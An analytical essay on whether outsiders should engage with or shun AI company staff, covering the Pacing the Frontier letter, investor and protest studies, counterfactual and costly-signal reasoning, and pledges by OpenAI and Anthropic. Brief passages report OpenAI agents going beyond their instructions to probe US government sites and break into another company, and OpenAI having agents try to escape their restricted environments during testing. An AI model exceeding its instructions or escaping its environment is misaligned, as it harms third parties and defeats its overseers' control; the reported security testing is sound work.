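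Shaming can make people harder to persuade. A second commenter distinguished between telling people that they are doing something bad and telling them that they are bad. People who accept that they are bad may feel free to behave worse, and others may stop trying to reason with them. A third thought that calling AI researchers evil drives away the ones who might have changed their minds. An alignment researcher at OpenAI made a similar objection to one call for stigma, saying that it gave no motive to talk to the people behind it. A supporter of stigma could answer that it is aimed at students deciding whether to apply, not at current employees. That would be a fair answer if stigma does reduce applications, but none of these writers offers evidence that it does.

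An outsider can also avoid much of the confusion about responsibility by criticising the company publicly while still meeting its staff, although the staff might cancel the meetings.

For anyone considering engagement now, the most serious claim is that it has already failed. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) tells employees who hope to influence their company that they are deluded and should quit. Elmore titled another post *"Influence from within" on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*. Some campaigners who share this view refuse even to be friends with AI company staff, but still offer to help anyone who wants to leave or pass on damaging information.

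Gabriel Alfour, who writes about preventing superintelligent AI, blames the community around LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, for supporting Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic while fearing what they might build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the forum's founders, introduced DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, worked at OpenAI on training models with human ratings of their answers, a technique that later helped make ChatGPT possible. Alfour concludes that a company racing to build AGI will use all its research to go faster, including research labelled as safety.

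These examples show that well-meant help can speed a company up. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened without it, because DeepMind might have found another investor and OpenAI another way to train a chatbot. They also concern money, introductions and employment more than criticism or testing. If the fact that companies are still racing means engagement has failed, it means protest has too.

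A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period* argues that engagement is likely to fail because people overestimate how much they influence others and underestimate how much others influence them. The commenter suspects that almost everyone thinks they exert more influence than they receive, though the two must be equal across a whole group. This doesn't show which way influence runs between a particular evaluator and a particular company, but it should make outsiders question their confidence in their own influence. The ways companies win outsiders over are a large part of the case against engagement.

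### Treating a company as an enemy

Alfour's essay *How to think about enemies* argues that people should recognise their enemies, because those who refuse to do so lose to enemies who recognise them. It does not argue for isolation. His main example is Greenpeace, which opposes nuclear power and carbon markets. He tells readers who favour those things that Greenpeace is their enemy, meaning that the two sides have lasting, conflicting interests, expect no reconciliation soon, and will predictably work against each other. He does not mean that Greenpeace is evil, and he thinks most of its supporters are nice people.

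Alfour also thinks that enemies can usually negotiate, debate, or at least talk. They rarely disagree about everything, and they are more polite to opponents who have some power. In later comments, he applied this idea to AGI companies, which he expects to remain enemies until they build superintelligence or someone durably prevents them from doing so. He recommended calling more organisations enemies while staying cordial and professional with them. An outsider who took this advice would still meet OpenAI's staff, but would assume the company will use whatever it learns for its own purposes.

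*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* warns that people who expect the other side to want their destruction stop looking for arrangements that would benefit both, and that this expectation can be self-fulfilling. Its public example is a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that AI company leaders would discard him if they could. One commenter replied that hostility is often one-sided, and that if a company already treats its critics as opponents, the critics lose by being the last to notice. Another argued that gaining leverage over such a company gives it a reason to negotiate.

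Both concerns seem reasonable, though nobody in this exchange has measured anything. The concerns apply to different choices, so an outsider can prepare for a company to act against them without publicly calling its leaders monsters.

### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

The two sides also disagree about what insiders believe. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) provides some evidence. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies published this letter on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They warned that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

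The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

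In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Andrew Trask's count of the signatures, which Trask compared with each company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures, evening of 28 July | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough, partly because LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect staff list and people were still signing. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. Treating everyone who did not sign as an opponent would be a mistake, because some may not have seen the letter, may have disliked the wording, or may avoid public statements about their employer.

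The clearest evidence of division comes from four people who did sign, and an outsider who treated them as a single bloc would misjudge most of them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must coordinate to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam hoped any governance tools would not become excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

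A signature also doesn't show that someone would support a slowdown at their own company while rivals carried on. The letter is addressed to the government and says that competition prevents companies from acting alone. Signing wasn't necessarily an act of dissent, either. At Anthropic the chief executive signed and the company backed the letter, so an employee there risked little by signing and might even have felt some pressure to.

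The letter is better evidence that outsiders and insiders can produce something together. The Decoder reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, which presumably required a lot of contact with company staff. Nobody knows how many people would have signed without the Hugging Face attack.

That cooperation required softer wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development to stop, was glad that the letter existed but criticized it for "softpedaling". He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred Soares's sentence, but thought that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures, which Soares did not need for his own statement. Mowshowitz judged the letter to be about as explicit as it could be with that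 many people behind it.

Supporters of isolation can cite the same names for their side. Gao believes he is living through a deadly race, and he works for one of the competitors. If even he stays, persuading more of his colleagues may change their opinions without changing what they build. But six of the dozen employees who spoke to The Irish Times said that by September some staff were urging top executives to pause development. These accounts are anonymous and don't show how many people took part, but they suggest that the worry had moved beyond an open letter. Refusing to deal with any insiders would cut off the staff arguing for a pause.

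### Evidence from shareholders and protest movements

Nobody has run an experiment in which outsiders are friendly to some AI companies and hostile to others. The closest evidence comes from studies of protest and from investors, who have long argued about whether to talk to harmful companies or sell their shares.

*Active Ownership* (Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, 2015) examines the records of a large institutional investor that pressed US public companies to change their environmental, social and governance practices. Of its 2,152 attempts at 613 companies between 1999 and 2009, 18% succeeded, taking about a year and a half on average. When an attempt succeeded, the company's shares rose about 7% more than expected in the year after the first contact. Failed attempts had no noticeable effect on share prices. Success was more likely when the company cared about its reputation and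 could afford the change. Cooperation among investors also helped with environmental and social requests.

An 18% success rate would be excellent for an outsider trying to delay a dangerous release, but there are good reasons to expect less. The investor could vote or sell its shares, while METR can do neither. The investor also chose its targets and kept the records of its own success, and many of its requests may have been easy to grant. The share price results measure profit, not safety. A year and a half is also a long time in AI development, where OpenAI planned to replace its flagship model within about six weeks. The findings about reputation and cooperation probably apply best to AI companies. They suggest that several outsiders making the same request to a company worried about its public image will do better than one outsider acting alone.

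*Exit versus Voice* (Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a mathematical model where companies can pay to stop harming others and some people care at least slightly about that harm. "Voice" means voting as a shareholder, and "exit" means selling the shares or boycotting the product.

Voice, which here means voting as a shareholder, is powerful in the model because each shareholder pays only a tiny part of the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company does $100 million of harm and could prevent it for $60 million. A shareholder who owns 0.001% of the company would lose $600 if it did. If she values a dollar of net benefit to everyone else at a hundredth of a cent to herself, the $40 million gain to society is worth $4,000 to her, so she votes to prevent the harm. If most shareholders are like her, the company prevents it. Exit,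 or selling her shares, is weaker because less scrupulous investors buy them and ask only a modest discount for the extra risk. But if most shareholders are entirely selfish, they will outvote her, and exit then does more good than voice.

This result is weak support for engagement by outside advisers to AI companies, who lack the control that voters have in the model. The companies' directors and owners most resemble the model's shareholders. The model's account of exit is more useful. A worried engineer who turns down a job is rather like an investor who sells, since someone else will probably take it. An evaluator with a rare reputation is harder to replace, so its refusal could do more than the model predicts. The model also implies that the value of voice depends on who holds the votes, and the voters may change as OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public.

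The third piece of evidence concerns the groups that stay outside. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about the animal rights movement and the other about the climate movement. Participants read about a moderate group, and the researchers varied what they read about a more radical group in the same movement. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but the group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

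This gives only limited support to the idea that harsh critics help the people who engage. The participants were members of the public reading short descriptions, while an AI executive may know both groups personally and blame one for the other's actions. The tactics that produced the effect were also far more extreme than refusing to invite someone to a seminar. Destroying property or hurting people would be wrong even if it improved the moderates' image, and none of the writers discussed here proposes it. It is unclear whether lawful hostility, such as calling Carlsmith a sellout, makes METR look more reasonable to Anthropic.

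### A break-even calculation

None of this evidence gives an outsider the numbers needed for a particular decision, but a calculation with invented numbers can show which quantities matter most.

Suppose an evaluator could spend six months privately briefing a company's staff about flaws in how it monitors its AI agents. The evaluator hopes that the company will delay a release until it has fixed them. Call the value of that delay 100 points. The net value of engaging is then

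*net value = (p × 100) − (q × L) − (r × W)*

where

- *p* is how much the briefings raise the chance of a delay, say 5 percentage points;
- *q* is how much the evaluator's association with the company lowers the chance that lawmakers require independent audits, say 0.5 points, because the company looks responsible already;
- *L* is the value of that law, say 400;
- *r* is the chance that the evaluator drops a public warning to protect the relationship, say 10%;
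- *W* is the value of that warning, say 10.

The evaluator gains 5 points from the briefings. Subtracting 2 points for the credibility lent to the company and 1 for lost independence leaves a net gain of 2 points, so the evaluator should engage.

The answer is fragile because it reverses if *p* is below 3 percentage points instead of 5, or if *q* is above 1 instead of 0.5. The chance of dropping the warning would have to triple, to 30%, to change the result. The answer is proportionally most sensitive to *p*, the chance of changing the decision, and a careful person could easily be wrong about that by a factor of five. This is a reason to find out whether the contact has any authority before worrying much about the other estimates.

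People who agree about every probability may still disagree about *L*. If the law is worth more than 800 points, or eight such delays, the evaluator should stay away. *L* will be far above 800 for someone who thinks that companies will never restrain themselves for long and that only binding rules can help, and much lower for someone who expects no useful law before the most dangerous models arrive. This may be what Elmore and 80,000 Hours really disagree about, and arguing about whether insiders are good people won't settle it.

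The sum also treats refusal as having no effect. If refusing publicly and explaining why raised the chance of the law passing by 0.5 points, refusal would be worth 2 points, the same as engaging. The result also depends on the evaluator being right about the monitoring, because persuading the company to follow bad advice would make things worse.

### Why some groups can engage while others press

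Different outsiders should put different numbers into the same formula. The table compares four cases, again with invented figures.

| Outsider | Gain from changing the decision | Credibility lent | Independence lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator giving private briefings | 5% of 100 = 5 | 0.5% of 400 = 2 | 10% of 10 = 1 | +2 |
| The same evaluator, after the company advertises the relationship | 5% of 100 = 5 | 1.5% of 400 = 6 | 10% of 10 = 1 | −2 |
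| Little-known technical specialist | 2% of 100 = 2 | 0.1% of 400 = 0.4 | 10% of 2 = 0.2 | +1.4 |
| Campaign group | 1% of 100 = 1 | 0.5% of 400 = 2 | 20% of 30 = 6 | −7 |

The specialist is less likely than the evaluator to change the decision. But the specialist is little known, so meeting insiders would do little for the company's reputation, and even a small chance of changing the decision is reason enough to meet them. The campaign group has a weaker case for meeting them, because company staff are unlikely to take its technical advice and it would risk its main asset, the freedom to attack the company in public. It can reasonably refuse to meet insiders while agreeing that the specialist should.

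Each group may also change the value of the other's work. If campaigners make it embarrassing for the company to ignore the flaws, the evaluator's chance of securing a delay might rise from 5 to 8 percentage points, and the net value of the briefings from 2 points to 5. If the campaigners gave up and joined the briefings, the chance might fall to 2 points, and the briefings would no longer be worth doing. This is one way to understand Alfour's remark that a polite request works better from someone with power, though the person asking doesn't have to be the one with the power.

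This division of labour can break down. The company can cite the friendly evaluator as proof that the campaigners are unreasonable, and the evaluator may be tempted to agree. Campaigners may start to shun the evaluator as well as the company. The two sides can prevent this without endorsing each other. The evaluator can decline to tell lawmakers that the company has things under control, and the campaigners can criticise the company's decisions rather than everyone who deals with it. One person would find it harder to do both jobs, because staff are unlikely to share test results with someone who has publicly attacked their morals.

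## Judging an insider by effects

For an outsider choosing which of a company's staff to deal with, asking what would be different if a person were not there is more useful than looking at their employer, stated beliefs or friendliness. Some people at Anthropic reduce the risk from its models, and others probably increase it. The Anthropic developer who put the chance of an AI disaster at 50% was working on making models more capable. A friendly contact may just enjoy the conversation.

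A person's *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Someone else would usually have filled the post, so the comparison is with what would have happened under that replacement. *Replaceability* is the extent to which the replacement would have done the same thing.

*effect = outcome with this person − outcome with the likely replacement*

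Both outcomes have to include whatever the person does to speed up capabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety researcher persuades her company to fix a flaw in its monitoring, which does 10 points of good. She also improves a training method, which brings more dangerous models closer and does 4 points of harm. Her likely replacement would have had a 50% chance of getting the flaw fixed, for an expected 5 points of good, and would have done only 1 point of harm through training. Her effect is (10 − 4) − (5 − 1), or 2 points. If she were a better engineer and her training method did 8 points of harm, her effect would be −2, and the world would be better off with her less capable replacement even though she was just as sincere.

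Sometimes a safety worker who leaves is not replaced. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, said that August that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). If he was right, OpenAI had not replaced many of those who left with people doing the same work. The realistic comparison for someone who left is then with nobody doing that work, which makes their earlier presence look more valuable. By contrast, a job training models at OpenAI would probably have attracted plenty of applicants.

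### Keeping a record

An outsider can estimate a contact's effect in five steps:

1. List the decisions the person could influence, and leave out those where they had no say.
2. Record what they argued for, if possible before anyone knows the outcome. People tend to remember having opposed decisions that went badly.
3. Find out what happened.
4. Estimate what the likely replacement would have done. A range is more honest than a single figure.
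5. Repeat this at set dates, such as every six months, and whenever the person changes jobs. Without set dates, an outsider is likely to reconsider a contact only after a pleasant surprise or a quarrel.

A private record of this kind could get an employee fired if it leaked, so it should contain no more than the outsider needs.

### Costly signals

Much of what insiders do is hidden from outsiders, who also need to predict how insiders will act when safety conflicts with the company's interests. Asking them isn't a reliable way to find out. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper by Kai Quek, starts from the problem that people can't credibly reveal what they privately know or intend when others know they have a reason to mislead.

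A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere person would lose a lot by doing, so it is evidence of sincerity. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies the idea to AI and defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they back down. It describes four mechanisms for governments and companies. The last column of the table extends them to individuals.

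| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example for a company | Example for an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public commitment | Promising publicly to test its models | Saying publicly that she will resign if a model ships without a certain safeguard |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building expensive test facilities | Giving up shares in order to speak freely |
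| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Accounting for how it uses AI chips | Letting an outsider review her team's decisions every quarter |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of recovering some of it | Investing in models that are easier to interpret | Spending a year on a safety tool that may later save her team time |

Bayes' rule shows how much an insider's action should change an outsider's mind about whether the insider is sincere, meaning here that they would make a real sacrifice to reduce risk. The outsider starts with the odds that the insider is sincere and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a sincere person would do what the insider did, divided by the chance that an insincere person would.

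Suppose there is a 50% chance that a contact is sincere. The contact promises to pass on a safety question to a colleague, and does so. If 96% of sincere people and 80% of insincere people would keep such a promise, the ratio is 1.2, so the odds of sincerity rise from 1 to 1 to 1.2 to 1, or 55%. Suppose instead that the contact turns down a promotion in protest at an unsafe release. If 50% of sincere people and only 10% of insincere people would do that, the ratio is 5, and the probability rises from 50% to 83%.

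By the same figures, only 4% of sincere people would break the easy promise, compared with 20% of insincere ones, so breaking it cuts the probability that someone is sincere from 50% to 17%. Accepting the promotion cuts it only to 36%, because half of the sincere people would accept it too. An outsider therefore learns a lot when someone breaks an easy promise but little when they keep it, and should not dismiss someone for failing to make a sacrifice.

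Nine kept promises that were easy to keep are weaker evidence of sincerity than the refused promotion, because an insincere person who wants a good reputation would keep all nine for the same reason. If each promise were independent evidence, the nine together would be about as strong as the refusal, since 1.2 to the ninth power is about 5.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to that amount. OpenAI gave it a much smaller share of the regular budget and routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1–2%, on the oldest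 hardware.

The promise was too vague to tie OpenAI's hands. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Under the last schedule, nobody could have shown a breach for years. OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. It later told US senators that it had committed the computing power to AI safety across the company, not to one team. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, in which OpenAI used the promise to show how serious it was about the new team's work. An outsider in 2023 should have treated the pledge as weak evidence of what OpenAI intended to do.

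An outsider can learn something about OpenAI from the broken pledge, but much less about anyone who worked there. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team that its requests had failed. According to the sources, others took part in those decisions, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. An outsider who knew only that McGrew delivered the news would have blamed too few people. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn's questions.

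The team's leaders are easier to assess. Jan Leike asked for more computing power, didn't get it, and resigned. He then criticised OpenAI publicly while its exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who did so. Altman said OpenAI had never used that clause and was changing it. Even so, a departing employee could not have counted on keeping the shares, so Leike's criticism is better evidence of sincerity than the pledge was.

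Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, is a rarer case because people could see what happened after he lost his influence. In November 2023 he voted as a board member to fire Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never went back to work at the company. Five sources told Kahn that the team's shortage of computing power got worse after that. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough political capital to argue successfully for its share. This suggests that his presence had helped the team get computing power.

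The before-and-after comparison probably overstates Sutskever's effect. One source said the shortages had troubled the team from the beginning. The failed attempt to remove Altman may also have turned management against the team, and if so, Sutskever's vote caused some of the damage that people noticed after he was gone. A fair record would include both his earlier help and any damage his vote caused.

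### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models were about to reach a new capability level and it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for dropping this commitment. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models alone. According to Slashdot, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

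The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that from its second version the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think a pause was already unlikely and largely agree with Anthropic's reasons. But they argue that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and that a published report on those risks will not get the same reaction.

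Some employees had described the policy as much firmer. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic staff saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Those employees may have been sincere but wrong about what their employer would do. An outsider who heard them should now give less weight to promises that staff make on the company's behalf, but need not think worse of the staff.

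Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, has been unusually clear about his own part in the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he takes "significant responsibility" for the new version, which makes it possible to fill in most of his record.

| Step | Entry for Karnofsky |
|---|---|
| Decision he could influence | Whether to keep the pause pledge, and what to put in its place |
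| What he argued for | Dropping it, for about a year, while leading work on the new policy |
| What happened | Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. Anthropic now publishes risk reports and a list of safety goals |
| What a replacement would have done | Disputed |
| Next review | After Anthropic's next decision to train or release a major model |

Karnofsky believes the pledge was doing harm. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He also expected some rivals to treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. But he credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

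The hard part of judging Karnofsky by his effects is estimating what would have happened with someone else in his post. Kaplan, Amodei and the board all supported the change, so someone else in the post who wanted to keep the pledge might have failed. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy. If he is right, he mostly made the change happen sooner and got more information published in return.

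His effect looks much larger if the pledge would otherwise have survived until November, when METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its current threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had already used the same measure for the highest AI research threshold in its old policy. By Karnofsky's account, declaring that a model had crossed that older threshold would have required a pause or slowdown. Anthropic could still have disagreed with Cotra or used its exit clause, but removing the pledge nine months earlier may have spared it from doing either in public.

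Anthropic then slowed down anyway, announcing on 30 November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would give the company time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei describing "costly delays".

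It isn't clear how much these steps cost Anthropic. Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, and even an insincere company would accept a delay that investors reward. But the shares may have risen for another reason, and losing 100 engineers from model development is a real expense. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable, which would move an undecided outsider from 50% to 67% confidence that the company is sincere. Mowshowitz is similarly undecided about Anthropic's wider record, writing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices.

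The goals that replaced the pledge are easier to check. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, so this is closer to keeping an easy promise than to making a sacrifice that shows commitment.

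### OpenAI's training pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI said it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It wanted time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller-scale training and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the date).

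The September pause began hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, within a week of the announcement, but did not say so until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the separate weaknesses they had found.

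These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, but they are only moderate evidence that its leaders would give up much for safety. After its agents had broken into another company, even an executive who cared only about lawsuits would have had good reason to stop and fix the safeguards. Holding back Astra is somewhat better evidence. That model had no part in the Hugging Face attack, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

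The pauses provide almost no evidence about individuals. Altman had spoken in favour of slower development, and Amelia Glaese, the vice-president responsible for research and safety, described the new requirements. Neither fact shows who proposed stopping, who resisted, or whether OpenAI would have stopped without them. An outsider keeping a record on either of them should leave those entries blank rather than credit whoever made the announcement.

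### Hidden effects and shared credit

Blank entries are a serious problem for this method. If a researcher persuades a colleague not to use a risky training technique, outsiders may see nothing. The refusals of the Superalignment team's requests became public only because several people talked to a reporter, at some risk to their jobs or shares. The method therefore tends to favour insiders whose successes are visible, including those who are good at publicity.

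Effects can also arrive late. Paul Christiano's safety research at OpenAI helped make ChatGPT possible years later. Someone judging that research in the year he did it could easily reach the opposite conclusion from someone judging it today. Reviewing at set dates helps, but an outsider who has to decide this month whether to brief an insider can't wait for the later reviews.

Shared decisions cause a different difficulty. Suppose two advisers object to a release, and either objection would have been enough to stop it. The release would still have stopped if one adviser had been absent, so the formula gives each of them an effect of zero, though together they were responsible for the whole delay. Now suppose the company would stop only if both objected. Each can truthfully say that the delay would not have happened without them, so adding their effects together counts the same delay twice.

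For past decisions, it is best to assess the two advisers as a team and give little weight to how they divide the credit. For the next decision, an outsider can ask who is still undecided. If one objection is enough and one adviser is already certain to object, briefing the other adds little. If both must object, the undecided adviser is the person to talk to.

### "Someone worse would do it"

People can use the comparison with a replacement to excuse almost anything. An engineer who helps to build a dangerous model can say that someone else would have built it less carefully, and nobody can prove the engineer wrong because nobody can observe what would have happened. Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument for a whole company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says the idea behind Anthropic was that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. He admits that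 the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

Kokotajlo gave a reason to be suspicious of such arguments from insiders. He told Goldman that the majority view and staff incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company, so it is unsurprising when companies conclude that humanity would benefit if they won the race. He applied a milder version of the test to his own time at OpenAI, where he thought he had "probably made a positive difference" but wished he had left earlier.

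An outsider can at least ask who the likely replacement was and what the last person in the post did. The answer also has to treat good and bad effects alike, because people often describe the harm they do as inevitable but take credit for the good. An engineer who says that someone else would have written the same training code should also consider whether someone else would have raised the same safety concerns.

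The philosopher Bernard Williams thought the excuse could be inadequate even when it was true. In a 1973 essay against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, he described a chemist named George. George has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, but George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job will go to a rival with no scruples who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

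By the formula, George's effect would be positive because he would slow the work down. A utilitarian should therefore tell him to accept the job, and should find the question easy. Williams objected that this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is part of what makes his life his own. Telling him to set it aside because of what his rival would do treats him only as a means of producing results, and so attacks his integrity.

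In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that someone is complicit, roughly, if they knowingly contribute to wrongdoing by others. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they act, how much they contribute, and whether they share the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution can make someone complicit even if the wrong would have happened anyway, provided the contribution could have been essential, so the rival's existence doesn't clear George of complicity.

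Lepora and Goodin allow that complicity may sometimes be the right choice. One of their main cases is the aid agencies that worked in refugee camps after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Some of the people responsible for the killing controlled those camps and benefited from the aid, but many refugees depended on it. An agency might have been right to stay and still have had something to answer for. The same could be true of an engineer who takes a job training frontier models in order to make them safer.

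A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can reply that George's integrity does nothing for the people the weapons might kill. If his presence really would slow the research, then by staying away he puts strangers at greater risk to keep his own conscience clean. His distress counts too, but for much less than their lives.

Consequentialists can also accept many of the worries about George. He might be so unhappy that he achieves nothing, or he might gradually come to share the laboratory's outlook. His colleague might be wrong about the rival. If chemists with scruples generally refused such jobs, the laboratory might have trouble recruiting. These are all claims about effects, so they belong in the estimate. Consequentialists and Williams disagree about a case where George has checked all this and accepting the job would still have better effects than refusing it. Williams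 would say that George could still have a reason to refuse.

Outsiders can mostly leave that disagreement unresolved, because they can decide whether to deal with George now without deciding whether he should have taken the job. Complicity matters more when they are deciding whether to praise him, recommend his laboratory to students, or help with the research.

### When character helps

Effects are what matter, but character can help predict them, especially when the insider has little record. Saachi Jain had been OpenAI's interim head of safety for only about two months when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. An outsider who met her in July would have had few decisions from that post to examine and would have had to rely on how she had behaved in earlier posts. Character also helps when an outsider will never see the decision, or has only the insider's word for what happened.

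The most useful evidence comes from occasions when good behaviour was inconvenient, such as when the person corrected a mistake that had made their own work look better, or told their manager what they had told an outsider. Karnofsky's readiness to take responsibility for an unpopular change is evidence of candour, even for someone who thinks the change was bad, and a reason to believe his account of the next internal argument.

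An insider's character predicts their effects much less when they have little power. Leike seems to have meant what he said about safety, but that did not get his team the computing power it needed. An outsider who admired him in early 2024 could reasonably have trusted his description of the problem while looking for someone else to fix it.

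## What each side gives and gets

Staff at AI companies are busy, and few will keep answering an outsider's questions unless they get something useful in return. The outsider may want unpublished data or a change in the company's plans. The table lists what each side usually gives the other.

| Good | Given by | Who mainly benefits | Can the receiver check delivery? | Can the giver take it back? |
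|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Outsider | The team with the problem | Usually, by trying the advice | No |
| Research ready to use | Outsider | The team, and other companies if it is public | Yes, by testing it | No |
| Independent checking | Outsider | The company, its customers and the public | Partly, since a careless check can look like a careful one | Only by refusing the next check |
| Warnings | Outsider | Anyone the risk threatens | Often only after something goes wrong | No |
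| Recruits | Outsider | The company | Yes | No, though recruits can leave |
| Lent credibility | Outsider | The company | Roughly, from press coverage and customers' reactions | Partly, by criticising the company later |
| Outside pressure | Outsider | Insiders who already want the change | Yes, if it is public | Yes |
| Information | Insider | The outsider, and the public if the outsider may publish | Partly, since omissions are hard to see | No, but the company may forbid publication |
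| Model access | Insider | The outsider | Mostly, though it may not be the version staff use | Yes, at once |
| Computing credits | Insider | The outsider | Yes | Until the outsider spends them |
| Money | Insider | The outsider | Yes | Rarely, but the company can refuse to renew it |
| Jobs | Insider | The person hired | Yes | Yes |
| Status | Insider | The outsider | Yes | Partly, since invitations can stop |
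| Commitments | Insider | The public, if the company keeps them | Only later | Often |
| Changed decisions | Insider | The public | Sometimes | Often, at the next decision |

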